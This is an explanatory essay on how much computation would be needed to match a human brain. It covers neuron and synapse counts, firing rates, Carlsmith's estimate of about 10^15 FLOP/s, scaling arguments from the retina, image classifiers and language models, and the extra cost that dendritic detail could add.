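# How much computing a human mind would need, and what brain-scale machines show about it

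## What a brain does each second, and how computers are measured

Since at least the 1950s, people have tried to estimate how powerful a computer would have to be to match a human brain. They usually give the answer in arithmetic operations per second, sometimes with a figure for memory. Carlsmith (2020) collected estimates in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a survey for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They range from about 10^13 operations per second, with a few lower, to well beyond 10^25, so they differ by a factor of at least a trillion.

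Most of this spread comes from two disagreements. People disagree about how much of the activity in brain tissue contributes to thinking. Simulating the pulses that pass between cells would take fairly modest arithmetic, while simulating the chemistry inside every cell would take an enormous amount. They also disagree, often without noticing, about what it means to match a brain. Poor measurement of the brain explains only a small part of the spread, because neuroscientists know the number of brain cells to within a factor of two and the number of connections to within a factor of about ten.

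### Neurons, spikes and synapses

Neurons are the cells that carry the brain's fast signals. In a typical neuron, branching fibres called dendrites collect signals from other cells, and one long fibre, the axon, carries the neuron's signals away from the cell body. Pumps in the outer membrane move charged atoms in and out of the cell, which keeps a small voltage across the membrane. If the voltage rises to a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms pour in, and the voltage jumps for about a thousandth of a second. This jump, called a spike or action potential, travels along the axon to the tips of its many branches.

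Each tip ends at a synapse, a junction with another neuron across a very thin gap. A spike arriving there lets calcium into the tip, which can cause small sacs to release a chemical called a neurotransmitter into the gap. The neurotransmitter drifts across and binds to receptors on the second neuron, which open channels that push that neuron's voltage slightly up or down. One spike arriving at one synapse is a synaptic event, and most attempts to count what a brain does each second begin by counting these events.

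The synaptic weight is a single number that neuroscientists use to summarise how much a spike arriving through a synapse usually changes the receiving neuron's voltage. Suppose a neuron fires when its voltage rises by 1 unit. Two spikes that arrive together through synapses of weight 0.6 will make it fire. If a third spike arrives at the same moment through a synapse of weight −0.3, the total is 0.9 and the neuron does not fire. A real neuron adds up inputs from thousands of synapses while its charge steadily leaks away.

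Synaptic weights rise or fall with the recent activity of the neurons on either side of the synapse, over periods from fractions of a second to years. Whole synapses also grow and disappear. These changes are called plasticity, and learning depends on them. A model with fixed weights might use what a brain already knows, but it could not form lasting new memories as a brain does.

Carlsmith regards this basic account as settled, but it is incomplete. Some chemicals spread through the tissue and alter the behaviour of whole groups of neurons, some neurons pass current directly to their neighbours, and the brain's other cells, the glia, may do more than maintenance. It is much less clear how the brain turns all this into perception or thought, as the experts Carlsmith interviewed repeatedly told him.

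### Counting neurons and synapses

The usual figure for a human brain is 86 billion neurons. Until 2009 it was 100 billion, a number that appeared in textbooks for years although nobody could trace it to a measurement. The newer figure comes from the isotropic fractionator, a method that Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published in 2005. Neurons are packed very unevenly, so counting them in a few thin slices can give a misleading total. The isotropic fractionator avoids this problem by destroying the tissue's structure before the count.

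*Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* describes a method for counting brain cells. The researchers cut the brain into blocks and grind each block in detergent, which breaks the cells open but leaves their nuclei whole. They add a dye that makes DNA glow, then shake the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread. They count the nuclei in four tiny samples, each containing 60 to 300, and scale up to the whole volume. To tell neurons from other cells, they use an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of neurons. Some types of neuron lack NeuN, so the method can miss them.

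The figure of 86 billion neurons comes from four brains, all from men who died between the ages of 50 and 71. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) worked back from the published averages to the individual counts: 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. He then asked how precisely four brains can estimate the average for men in general. The standard deviation is 8.1 billion. Dividing by the square root of four gives a standard error of about 4.1 billion. With so small a sample, the 95% margin is 3.18 standard errors, or 13 billion either way, so the data fit any average from 73 to 99 billion.

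A later count by Lent's group, on five women aged 71 to 84, gave between 62 and 72 billion neurons, with an average of 67 billion. Each of the men's brains had more neurons than any of the women's, and nobody has explained why. The men were younger and had heavier brains, but neuron number did not follow brain weight among the five women. The two laboratories may also have differed in a step neither noticed. In *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, Lent (2025) defended the familiar figure and advised caution in using it, although his own group's average was well below it.

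This disagreement hardly affects estimates of computing power, since the highest and lowest of the nine brains differ by a factor of about 1.5. The location of the neurons matters more. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts 69 billion of them in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head that takes up a tenth of the brain's volume and is best known for helping to control movement. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer on which language and reasoning largely depend, has about 16 billion, so an average across all neurons mostly reflects those in the cerebellum.

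Synapses are harder to count. They are 200 to 500 nanometres across, so only an electron microscope can show them, and they start to decay shortly after death. Most sources give 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron and 10^14 to 10^15 in all. The best count covers only the neocortex, which is nearly all of the cerebral cortex. The average in five young men was 164 trillion synapses, with a variation of 17% from brain to brain.

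Different methods disagree by more than that. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* uses a density of 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre throughout the cortex. When Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues imaged about one cubic millimetre of a woman's temporal cortex in 2024, their software found 150 million. Software can miss synapses, and one piece of tissue from an epilepsy operation may not be typical. Still, a more than fourfold gap for similar tissue suggests how uncertain the total is.

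### How often neurons fire

After a spike, a neuron cannot fire again for a millisecond or two and recovers fully only after three or four. Its maximum rate is therefore somewhere between 250 and 1,000 spikes per second. The average rate is far lower and hard to measure.

Brain scanners cannot show single spikes in a person, because they blur together the activity of hundreds of thousands of cells. Researchers have to put electrodes into the brain, which they can do only in patients who are having surgery or have agreed to an implant. One team used a recent high-density probe in eight surgical patients and recorded 596 neurons in total, at most about a hundred at a time, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues report that neurons in human recordings of this kind typically fire 0.5 to 4 spikes per second at rest, and perhaps 10 to 20 in some cells during a task.

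These figures are probably too high. An electrode detects a neuron only when it fires, so the recorded averages leave out the quiet ones. *Neuron firing rates in humans*, by AI Impacts, a research group that gathers evidence on the future of AI, cites work suggesting that about 90% of neurons are too quiet to detect. If so, the true average would be roughly a tenth of the recorded one.

Energy use gives an independent check on how often neurons spike. Spikes take a lot of energy, so the brain's supply limits how many there can be. The brain runs on about 20 watts; *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives the range as 15 to 25. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated how much energy the cortex uses on spikes, and AI Impacts reworked his calculation. The cortex uses about 3.9 × 10^20 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, on spiking each minute, and one spike takes about 2.4 × 10^9 molecules.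 That allows 2.7 billion spikes per second among 19 billion cortical neurons, or about one spike per neuron every six or seven seconds. Lennie's own figure was 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. He also calculated that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and that 13 would take more than the whole body does.

The energy argument is the stronger of the two for the cortex because it does not depend on which cells an electrode detects. It is less reliable for the rest of the brain. AI Impacts scaled the cortical rate by volume and energy use to get a whole-brain average of about 0.3 spikes per second per neuron, with a high estimate of 1.8. Its best guess is 0.1 to 2, but it does not put great confidence in the result. Most neurons are in the small, crowded cerebellum, where scaling by volume may not work.

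Multiplying the number of synapses by the average firing rate gives the number of synaptic events per second. The number of synapses is uncertain by a factor of ten and the firing rate by a factor of twenty, so their product is uncertain by a factor of 200, or a little over two powers of ten. The remaining uncertainty, ten or so powers of ten, depends on how much calculation each event represents and whether synaptic events are the right thing to count.

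### Measuring a computer

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the machine stores as digits and an exponent, as in 6.02 × 10^23. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, so a machine that does a million additions in half a second runs at two million FLOP/s. A FLOP/s figure for a brain is an estimate of how much arithmetic a computer would need to do each second to get the same results as the brain. It does not imply that neurons do arithmetic.

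The total amount of computing and the rate per second are easy to mix up. According to figures Carlsmith cites, the image-recognition program ResNet-152 needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture, but training it took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times as much. Estimates of what a brain does per second cover running a finished system, not the computing needed to produce it.

Computers are also measured by memory capacity, which is how much data they can hold. One Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chip holds 288 gigabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified model of a mouse brain fills 1,000 to 2,000 gigabytes, so the model needs at least four chips, even though one could do the arithmetic fast enough. Memory bandwidth is how much data can move between memory and processor each second. A program that reads 1,000 gigabytes of synaptic weights a thousand times a second needs a bandwidth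 of a million gigabytes per second.

Peak performance is the rate a machine would reach if all its arithmetic units were busy all the time, and sustained performance is the rate it reaches on a given program. LineShine, in Shenzhen, led the TOP500 list of supercomputers in November 2026. Its peak is 2.736 × 10^18 FLOP/s, according to the Russian trade publication ServerNews in *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports its results on two standard tests. On Linpack, which solves a large set of equations where every unknown affects every other, it sustained 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 80% of peak. On HPCG, where each unknown affects only a few others and the processors spend most of their time waiting for data, it sustained 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, less than 1%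 of peak. Each neuron in a brain connects to only a few thousand of the billions of others, so a brain model probably resembles HPCG more than Linpack, and a supercomputer's peak and Linpack speeds are poor guides to how much of a brain it could simulate.

Brain models are also measured by their real-time factor, which is computing time divided by simulated time. A model of the human cerebellum on Japan's K computer took 578 seconds to simulate one second of activity, so its real-time factor was 578. A model with a factor of 1 would run at the same speed as a real brain.

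### Abilities, workings and experience

A machine that matches the brain could mean any of three things. The most modest is a task-matching system, a machine with the same abilities as the brain. Carlsmith's survey is about this goal. He defines a task as a relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and producing, within an hour, code that solves it. How the machine gets from input to output does not matter. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person and works nothing like a brain, and there is no reason to think that the brain's way of doing every other task needs the least computation. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge in sight is steel. Studying the steel bridge may show that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but not the smallest number that would work.

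A neuroscientist who wants to understand memory, or to test a drug on a model instead of a patient, needs the workings as well. Here Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation, following a 2008 report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original, by whatever means. An emulation gives them because it reproduces the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. Asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent something, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to fix the state of the brain that produced it. (Many researchers use "simulation" more loosely,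 for any run of a large network of model neurons, including networks that produce no behaviour at all.)

An emulation could need a much bigger machine than a task-matching system, because its builders cannot take shortcuts that change the causal processes it is meant to copy. How much bigger depends on the level of detail, and nobody yet knows which level is enough. An emulation also needs data that a task-matching system doesn't, starting with a map of the connections in an actual brain.

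The third goal is a machine that has experiences, one for which there is something it is like to see red or be in pain. Carlsmith deliberately leaves this out of his definition of a task, so a machine could fully meet his standard and we still wouldn't know whether it has experiences. If experience comes from the right pattern of cause and effect among neurons, a good enough emulation would have it, but a task-matching system with a different design might not. If experience depends on the physical make-up of the brain, even a perfect emulation on an ordinary computer might feel nothing, and its builders would need a different kind of hardware, no matter how many FLOP/s they had.

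## The view that about 10^15 operations per second is enough

Carlsmith thinks that a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s could probably do any mental task a human brain can, given the right software. That is not much computing. In 2020 an Nvidia V100 chip cost about $10,000 and had a peak speed of 10^14 FLOP/s, so ten of them could in theory have reached 10^15. Several other writers, some of them decades earlier, made estimates within a factor of about 100 of his. All of them were estimating the computing power needed to match the brain's performance on tasks.

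They support the view with two kinds of calculation. One counts the signals that pass between neurons and estimates how much arithmetic a computer would need to reproduce the effect of each. The other takes the amount of arithmetic a computer uses to do a task about as well as some part of the brain, and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith trusts the signal count more, though he describes all his numbers as back-of-the-envelope. He got parts of both calculations from Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now head of the AI company Anthropic.

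### The cost of a synaptic event

The signal count assumes that a neuron can affect the rest of the brain only through the signals it sends to other cells. A model can therefore leave out any chemistry inside the neuron that never changes those signals, and the other cells will behave just as before. For chemistry that does change the signals, the model can use any shortcut that gets the change right.

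Most of the signals in Carlsmith's count are spikes arriving at synapses. He assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second on average. Multiplying these ranges gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses per second.

Carlsmith's lowest estimate for the computation needed each time a spike arrives at a synapse is 1 FLOP. The model adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one addition. Artificial neural networks usually need both a multiplication and an addition per connection, because their units send each other graded numbers. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so the multiplication is unnecessary. The addition can also be fairly imprecise. Published estimates of how much information a synapse's strength holds range from less than one bit to about five, and the neuron's voltage seems to carry six or seven. Carlsmith guesses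 that 8-bit numbers would be enough, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers.

Carlsmith's upper estimate is 100 FLOP per event, mostly to model timing. A real synapse changes the receiving neuron's voltage gradually, because the channels that the neurotransmitter opens take time to close again. The shape of this rise and fall can affect when the neuron fires. In 2010, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP for modeling it, spread over about 20 milliseconds. Synapses are also unreliable. Some release neurotransmitter on fewer than one spike in ten, others on more than nine in ten. A computer can imitate this with little computation by drawing random numbers, although the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that the brain might use the randomness in more complicated ways. The rest of the 100 FLOP is a margin for whatever the simple model leaves out.

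The estimates range from 10^13 FLOP/s, for 10^13 events per second at 1 FLOP each, to 10^17 FLOP/s, for 10^15 events per second at 100 FLOP each. The middle of this range, in powers of ten, is 10^15 FLOP/s.

The calculation counts no operations for a synapse while no spike is arriving, and this assumption matters more than any of the FLOP counts it uses. By Carlsmith's figures, a synapse receives a spike only once every one to ten seconds. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse every millisecond, which would require 10^17 to 10^18 FLOPs per second even at 1 FLOP per update. Carlsmith regards the wasted updates as an engineering problem, since nothing in the brain requires them. That is reasonable if the question is how much arithmetic would be enough in principle, but a real machine might still have to do the extra work, because much of today's hardware is poor at skipping calculations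 whose inputs are zero.

### Adding firing and learning

A model also has to work out when each neuron fires, which takes about as much computing as the synapses do. There are thousands of synapses for every neuron, but a model synapse has to be updated only when a spike arrives, while a model neuron's voltage usually has to be updated at least a thousand times per simulated second. These two differences roughly cancel out.

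Carlsmith's range for firing comes from three models, which he scales up to a round 10^11 neurons:

| Model neuron | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit from an artificial neural network | 1 | 10 ms | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model | 13 | 1 ms | 13,000 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1,200,000 | about 10^17 |

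The artificial unit only adds up its inputs and passes on the total if it is above zero. The Hodgkin–Huxley model uses equations for the currents through different channels in the membrane. Eugene Izhikevich designed the model in the middle row to produce the same variety of firing patterns as Hodgkin–Huxley with far less arithmetic, and Carlsmith treats it as a sensible default. He thinks many computational neuroscientists would consider Hodgkin–Huxley more than a task-matching system needs. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter account of the same work, Carlsmith (2020) says this much computation is also enough for some simple models of what dendrites do. More elaborate models of dendrites would need far more.

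Less computing might also be enough. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, suggested that a program could collect a neuron's inputs for a while and then calculate all the spikes it would have fired in that time, instead of checking for a spike at every step.

The computing needed for learning is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how the brain learns. Carlsmith considered how much known methods would need. Hebbian rules, a classic family of models of plasticity, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP for each change to a synaptic weight. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, sends an error signal backwards through the network. This takes about as much computing as running the network forwards, so it doubles the total. In 2016, Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed a more elaborate model of the synapse, with several linked variables that change at different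 speeds, so that new memories do not quickly overwrite old ones. Carlsmith's very uncertain guess is that this would multiply the computing needed by 2 to 30. Some machine learning methods need vastly more than any of these, but he found nobody who thought the brain used them.

Carlsmith also had two indirect reasons to expect learning to take little computation. The first is that many of the changes are slow. In one study of adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit, appeared or disappeared in two weeks. The second is that, by Peter Lennie's estimate, ordinary signalling uses more than half of the neocortex's energy, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. The energy argument is weak, as he admits, because a process can use very little energy and still take a lot of arithmetic to simulate.

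Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per synaptic event for learning, the same as for the event itself. This is the least secure part of his estimate, because the figures for learning all come from methods already invented, and people learn many things from far fewer examples than those methods need. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording told Carlsmith that the brain might also learn by adjusting its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses. Carlsmith replies to this sort of worry that being unable to rule out a high number is no reason to make it the best guess.

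By Carlsmith's estimates, signalling at synapses, neuron firing and learning each take up to about 10^17 FLOP/s. Adding them together would triple the top of the range, but he ignores the factor of three because his inputs are so rough. He adds nothing for the brain's other chemical signals or for glia because he considers them slower, less precise or less common than spikes, or less clearly involved in thinking.

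### Four older counts

Earlier authors had also used Carlsmith's method of multiplying a number of synapses by a firing rate. The best known of those he quotes include Ralph Merkle in 1989, Nick Bostrom in 1998, Ray Kurzweil in 1999 and Max Tegmark in 2017.

| Author | Synapses | Spikes per second | Allowance per event | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | 10^15 | 10 | 1 operation | 10^16 |
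| Bostrom | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 bits | about 10^17 |
| Kurzweil | 10^14 | 200 | 1 calculation | 2 × 10^16 |
| Tegmark | 10^15 | 1 | 1 FLOP | 10^15 |

Merkle and Kurzweil are only a factor of two apart, but this is partly luck. Merkle assumed ten times as many synapses, and Kurzweil assumed a firing rate twenty times as high. (The totals in this literature are not always even the product of the inputs. In 1990 the chip designer Carver Mead multiplied 10^16 synapses by ten pulses per second and got 10^16.)

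By Lennie's calculation, most of these firing rates are far above what the brain's energy supply allows. With Carlsmith's rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, Kurzweil's total falls to between 10^13 and 10^14, Merkle's to between 10^14 and 10^15, and Bostrom's to at most about 2.5 × 10^15. Using the lower rate strengthens the case that 10^15 operations per second is enough.

The four authors' estimates are not independent support for this view, because all four authors assume that the synaptic event is the right thing to count and that a computer can handle each one in a few simple steps. If an event takes 10,000 FLOP, all four estimates are wrong. Merkle also used the brain's energy use to work out how far spikes could travel and how many synapses they would pass on the way, which gave him 2 × 10^15 synaptic operations per second. This is a useful check on the number of events, but not on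 how much arithmetic each one requires.

### Scaling up from the retina

In 1988 Hans Moravec, who built robots that could see, asked how much computing it would take to do the retina's job, instead of counting synapses. The retina, a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does the first processing of an image and sends the results to the brain through the optic nerve, a bundle of about a million fibres.

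Moravec took the retina's job to be detecting edges and movement. In his experience with robots, one such detection took about 100 calculations. He supposed that each fibre of the optic nerve reports on its own small patch of the scene. He allowed ten detections per second for each patch, because people stop being able to tell separate images apart at about ten per second. The retina then needs

1,000,000 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second.

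He put the weight of the retina at 0.02 grams, which makes the brain about 75,000 times heavier. He rounded this up to 100,000 and got 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

Weight is only one possible basis for scaling up from the retina to the brain. Sarpeshkar gives the retina's weight as 0.4 grams, twenty times Moravec's figure, which would cut the multiplier to about 4,000. Scaling by energy use also gives about 4,000, while scaling by neurons gives 1,000 to 10,000 and by synapses 100,000 to a million. Carlsmith therefore gets estimates for the brain ranging from 10^12 to 10^15 operations per second from Moravec's figure for the retina. Anders Sandberg argued that neurons were the better basis, because different tissues are built differently. Moravec answered that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, so counting cells would give too low a total for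 the brain.

The retina also does much more than Moravec allowed for. It can anticipate where a moving object is going, it responds when an expected flash in a regular series doesn't come, and it adjusts to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day. A group led by Niru Maheswaranathan has since trained artificial networks to predict the spikes that salamander retinal cells send in response to natural images, and a group led by Eleanor Batty has done the same with primate retinas. Carlsmith estimates that their networks would need 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole human retina. Scaling these figures up by the same factors as before gives between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain, well above Moravec's estimate.

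These higher numbers depend heavily on how the computation is divided among cells. The salamander network does most of its work in its first layer, and every cell it predicts can use the results. It uses around 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell if it predicts about ten cells, but only about 10^7 if it predicts 2,500. Carlsmith used the lower figure, without much confidence. He also compared the network, which uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s on black-and-white images of 50 by 50 pixels, with an ordinary image classifier, EfficientNet-B2. The classifier recognises what is in much larger colour images with about half as much computation, so the salamander network is probably inefficient. It also has a stricter task than Moravec's program, since it has to reproduce the retina's spikes rather than just find edges.

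Even with an exact figure for the retina, we wouldn't know whether the retina is typical of the brain. Signals pass through it almost entirely in one direction, while the cortex is full of loops. Retinal cells also have fewer connections than cortical cells. Light has to pass through most of the retina's layers to reach the cells that detect it, which limits how the retina can be built. The retina probably also changes much less with experience, and this may be the most serious difference, because the amount of computing the brain needs for learning is so uncertain.

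But Markus Meister, who studies the retina, told Carlsmith that it is not particularly simple compared with other circuits, and that it probably has about a hundred types of cell. Moravec thought that evolution had packed computation more densely into the retina than into most of the brain, because seeing is so important to survival. If so, scaling up from the retina gives too high a total. The dispute is still open because nobody has measured the computation in a gram of retina and a gram of cortex.

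### Images, speech and translation

Image classifiers allow a similar comparison with the visual cortex, the brain region that processes signals from the retina. EfficientNet-B2 sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The right label is among its top five guesses about 95% of the time, roughly the score of a person who took the same kind of test. It uses about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images per second, and at that speed the program needs about 10^10 FLOP/s.

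To scale this up, Carlsmith estimates how much of the brain does the same job. He puts 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons in the visual cortex. For his middle estimate, he assumes that 1% of the visual cortex's capacity is used for this kind of classification, which is 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. He also multiplies the program's computing requirement by 100, to 10^12 FLOP/s, because people recognise many more kinds of thing and cope better with unusual pictures. Dividing 10^12 by 0.1% gives 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain, and dividing by 0.01% gives 10^16. Under other assumptions, the total ranges from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17.

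He says he made up both of the important numbers, so their product is not much of a measurement. The share of the visual cortex that classifies photographs may not be measurable, because no separate piece of tissue does that job. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" In mice, the same neurons in the primary visual cortex respond both to pictures and to the animal's own movements. When researchers recorded 307 neurons in that area in monkeys, what the animal was looking at explained more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of them.

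The result also depends on the program chosen. EfficientDet-D7, which finds and labels several objects in one picture, uses 300 times as much arithmetic per image as EfficientNet-B2. Still, for the brain to need well over 10^17 FLOP/s, the work of just 1% of the primary visual cortex would have to take a thousand times as much arithmetic as EfficientNet-B2 does. Carlsmith considers this a weak reason to think that his range is not much too low.

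In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer and futurist Eric Drexler made similar comparisons for several tasks to estimate how many brains' worth of work a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s could do. Baidu's Deep Speech 2 transcribed speech about as accurately as a person and used about 10^9 FLOP/s, so the machine could transcribe a million conversations at once. If following speech takes at least 0.1% of a brain, that is the work of at least a thousand brains. Google's translation system used about 10^11 FLOP/s to translate a sentence every second, so the machine could run 10,000 copies. If translation takes 1% of a brain, they do the work of a hundred brains.

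In all of Drexler's comparisons, the machine matched between 10 and 1,000 brains. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a page that collects published estimates, reports his conclusion that the human brain's basic capacity is less than 10^15 FLOP/s. Even if he overestimated the share of the brain used for each task tenfold, the machine would still match at least one brain. But he had to guess those shares, as Carlsmith did, and the systems he used were good at narrow tests. A person who translates a sentence usually also understands what it is about, and it is hard to say how much of the brain that takes.

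### What a language model uses

A language model does a far wider range of work than any of the programs Drexler used. It reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. Its parameters are numbers, most of which set the strength of a connection in its network. For each token, the model uses each active parameter in about two operations: it multiplies a signal by the parameter and adds the result to a running total. So its running rate is roughly

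2 × active parameters × tokens per second.

The word "active" matters because many models use only some of their parameters for any one token. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the size of its V3 model at the end of 2024. It has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token, so a token costs about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP. At 50 tokens per second, much faster than people read, a single conversation takes 3.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s. At the speed of ordinary speech, around four tokens per second, it takes about 3 × 10^11. (The formula leaves out the work of comparing each new token with the text before it, which grows as the text gets longer.)

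V3 at 50 tokens per second therefore uses less than half a percent of 10^15 FLOP/s. More capable models have come out since, and the companies that make the strongest ones mostly keep their sizes secret. But to use 10^15 FLOP/s at 50 tokens per second, a model would need 10 trillion active parameters, about 270 times as many as V3.

This is stronger evidence about the brain if the model can do the brain's tasks. Besides the software problem, Carlsmith's examples of such tasks were reviewing a scientific paper within a week and getting a perfect score on a new set of problems from the Putnam mathematics competition within six hours. The strongest language models now do work of this kind, often by writing out long chains of reasoning or by running many copies together, and all of that computation should be counted. A thousand copies of V3 at 50 tokens per second would use 3.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s.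 However, a model that finishes an hour's work in six minutes could run at a tenth of the rate and still be on time.

V3 doesn't do other parts of the brain's job, such as controlling a body and handling a constant stream of sights and sounds. A brain also changes its synapses as it works, while V3's parameters stay fixed during use, and V3 loses what it picks up in a conversation once the text is gone. On the other hand, a language model can answer questions on more subjects, in more languages, than any one person could.

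Drexler's method would express all this as a percentage of the brain's work. If V3 does 10% of that work, the whole brain needs about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. At 1% it needs about 4 × 10^14, and at 0.1% about 4 × 10^15. Nobody knows which percentage is right, and the wheelbarrow problem is worse here than it was for photographs. The model's running rate is much better evidence about particular tasks. If a model can do a task to a human standard, the arithmetic it used was enough for that task, and we don't have to guess what share of the brain's work it does.

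### Enough, the least possible, and equivalent

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain at every task, and he gives less than a 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10^21. These are his personal estimates. He trained as a philosopher and consulted more than 30 experts. He warns that the people who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. Some of them took much higher figures seriously.

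The figure of 10^21 is close to a limit set by physics. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of energy, so the brain's 20 watts is enough for at most 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. An ordinary operation on 8-bit numbers erases about eight bits, so an ideal computer with the brain's power supply could do about 10^21 such operations per second. This limit is not strict, because in theory a machine can do long calculations while erasing very few bits, but most of the experts Carlsmith asked doubted that the brain does this. A single spike in the cortex releases more than ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit, which suggests that the brain is not close to the limits of efficiency.

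Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s would probably be enough, but the minimum may be much lower. The brain may use more machinery than it needs because its parts are slow and noisy. Recordings from small networks of several thousand neurons suggest that their activity varies in only about ten independent ways, so a model might not have to follow every cell. Carlsmith finds the reasons for thinking his range is too high more convincing than the reasons for thinking it is too low. Christiano expects a limit to the savings, because he thinks the brain probably does some tasks in nearly the most efficient way possible while using most of its resources.

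Carlsmith also does not claim that the brain is equivalent to a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s. He illustrates the difficulty with a V100 chip, which has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 clock cycles per second. Somebody who did not know how the chip worked might allow 1 FLOP per transistor per cycle, much as people allow 1 FLOP per synaptic event, and conclude that it runs at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Its real peak is 10^14, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. We can check this estimate because engineers designed the V100 to do FLOPs and published the number. The brain has no such specification, and a count at the wrong level could just as easily miss something essential and come out too low.

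## The view that cell biology raises the requirement

Some neuroscientists doubt that a hundred arithmetic operations are enough to model everything that happens when a spike reaches a synapse. The receiving neuron has a branching tree of dendrites, dozens of kinds of ion channel and a changing mix of chemicals, and any of these can alter how it responds. If no short formula can summarise their effects, an estimate based on counting synaptic events will be too low, by an amount that depends on how much of the cell's internal detail a model has to include.

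A model can leave out the brain's small parts if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, call scale separation. An engineer can predict what a computer's logic circuits will do without tracking the currents inside them, because all that matters to the logic is whether a current is high or low. In a turbulent fluid, small eddies keep changing the large ones, so a forecast that leaves them out goes wrong. The brain could be like either. Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht found in 2008 that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, so small disturbances do sometimes grow. Engineers also design chips to keep the two scales separate, but the brain evolved, and Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that evolution adds complexity rather than simplifying.

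### Dendrites and ion channels

Carlsmith considers dendrites the largest source of uncertainty about how much computing a neuron's firing takes. Simple models treat them as wires that carry each input to the cell body, where the inputs add up. In a real dendrite, the combined effect of two inputs on the same branch can be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Branches also have voltage-sensitive channels and can produce spikes of their own. A team led by Jason Moore reported in 2017 that dendrites spiked five times as often as cell bodies when animals were in deep sleep and ten times as often when they explored. The team suggested that dendritic spikes might use most of the brain's energy, which would make it likely that they serve some function.

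Dario Amodei suggested a reason to think that modeling dendrites takes little extra computing. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding the inputs takes 1,000 FLOP and calculating whether it fires takes perhaps 10 more, or 1,010 in all. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, and each branch adds its 100 inputs and puts the total through its own 10-FLOP calculation before passing it on, the neuron takes 1,120 FLOP. Because dendrites form a tree, there can't be more of these branch calculations than inputs, so the total can rise only about elevenfold.

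This argument includes 1 FLOP for every input at every time step, whereas the estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s includes a synapse only when a spike arrives. At one spike per synapse per second, a neuron with 1,000 synapses receives an average of one spike per millisecond. It then needs 11 FLOP per millisecond, including 1 for the spike and 10 for the firing decision. If it also has 100 branches that each need 10 FLOP per millisecond, the total is 1,011 FLOP per millisecond, nearly a hundred times as much. For 10^11 neurons, that comes to about 10^17 FLOP/s.

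Other estimates allow more computing for dendrites. In 2005 Ray Kurzweil assumed 1,000 calculations for every spike arriving at a synapse and got a total of 10^19 calculations per second. One artificial network imitates a detailed model of a single cortical neuron. If every neuron in the brain needed its own copy, the total would be about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

The standard way to model a dendritic tree is to cut it into compartments, short lengths within which the voltage is nearly the same throughout. On heavily branched dendrites they may be 10 micrometres long or less. Sandberg and Bostrom allow 10,000 per neuron, about one per synapse. Each compartment needs its own equations, and with the Hodgkin–Huxley model the total is

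10^15 compartments × 1.2 million FLOP/s ≈ 10^21 FLOP/s.

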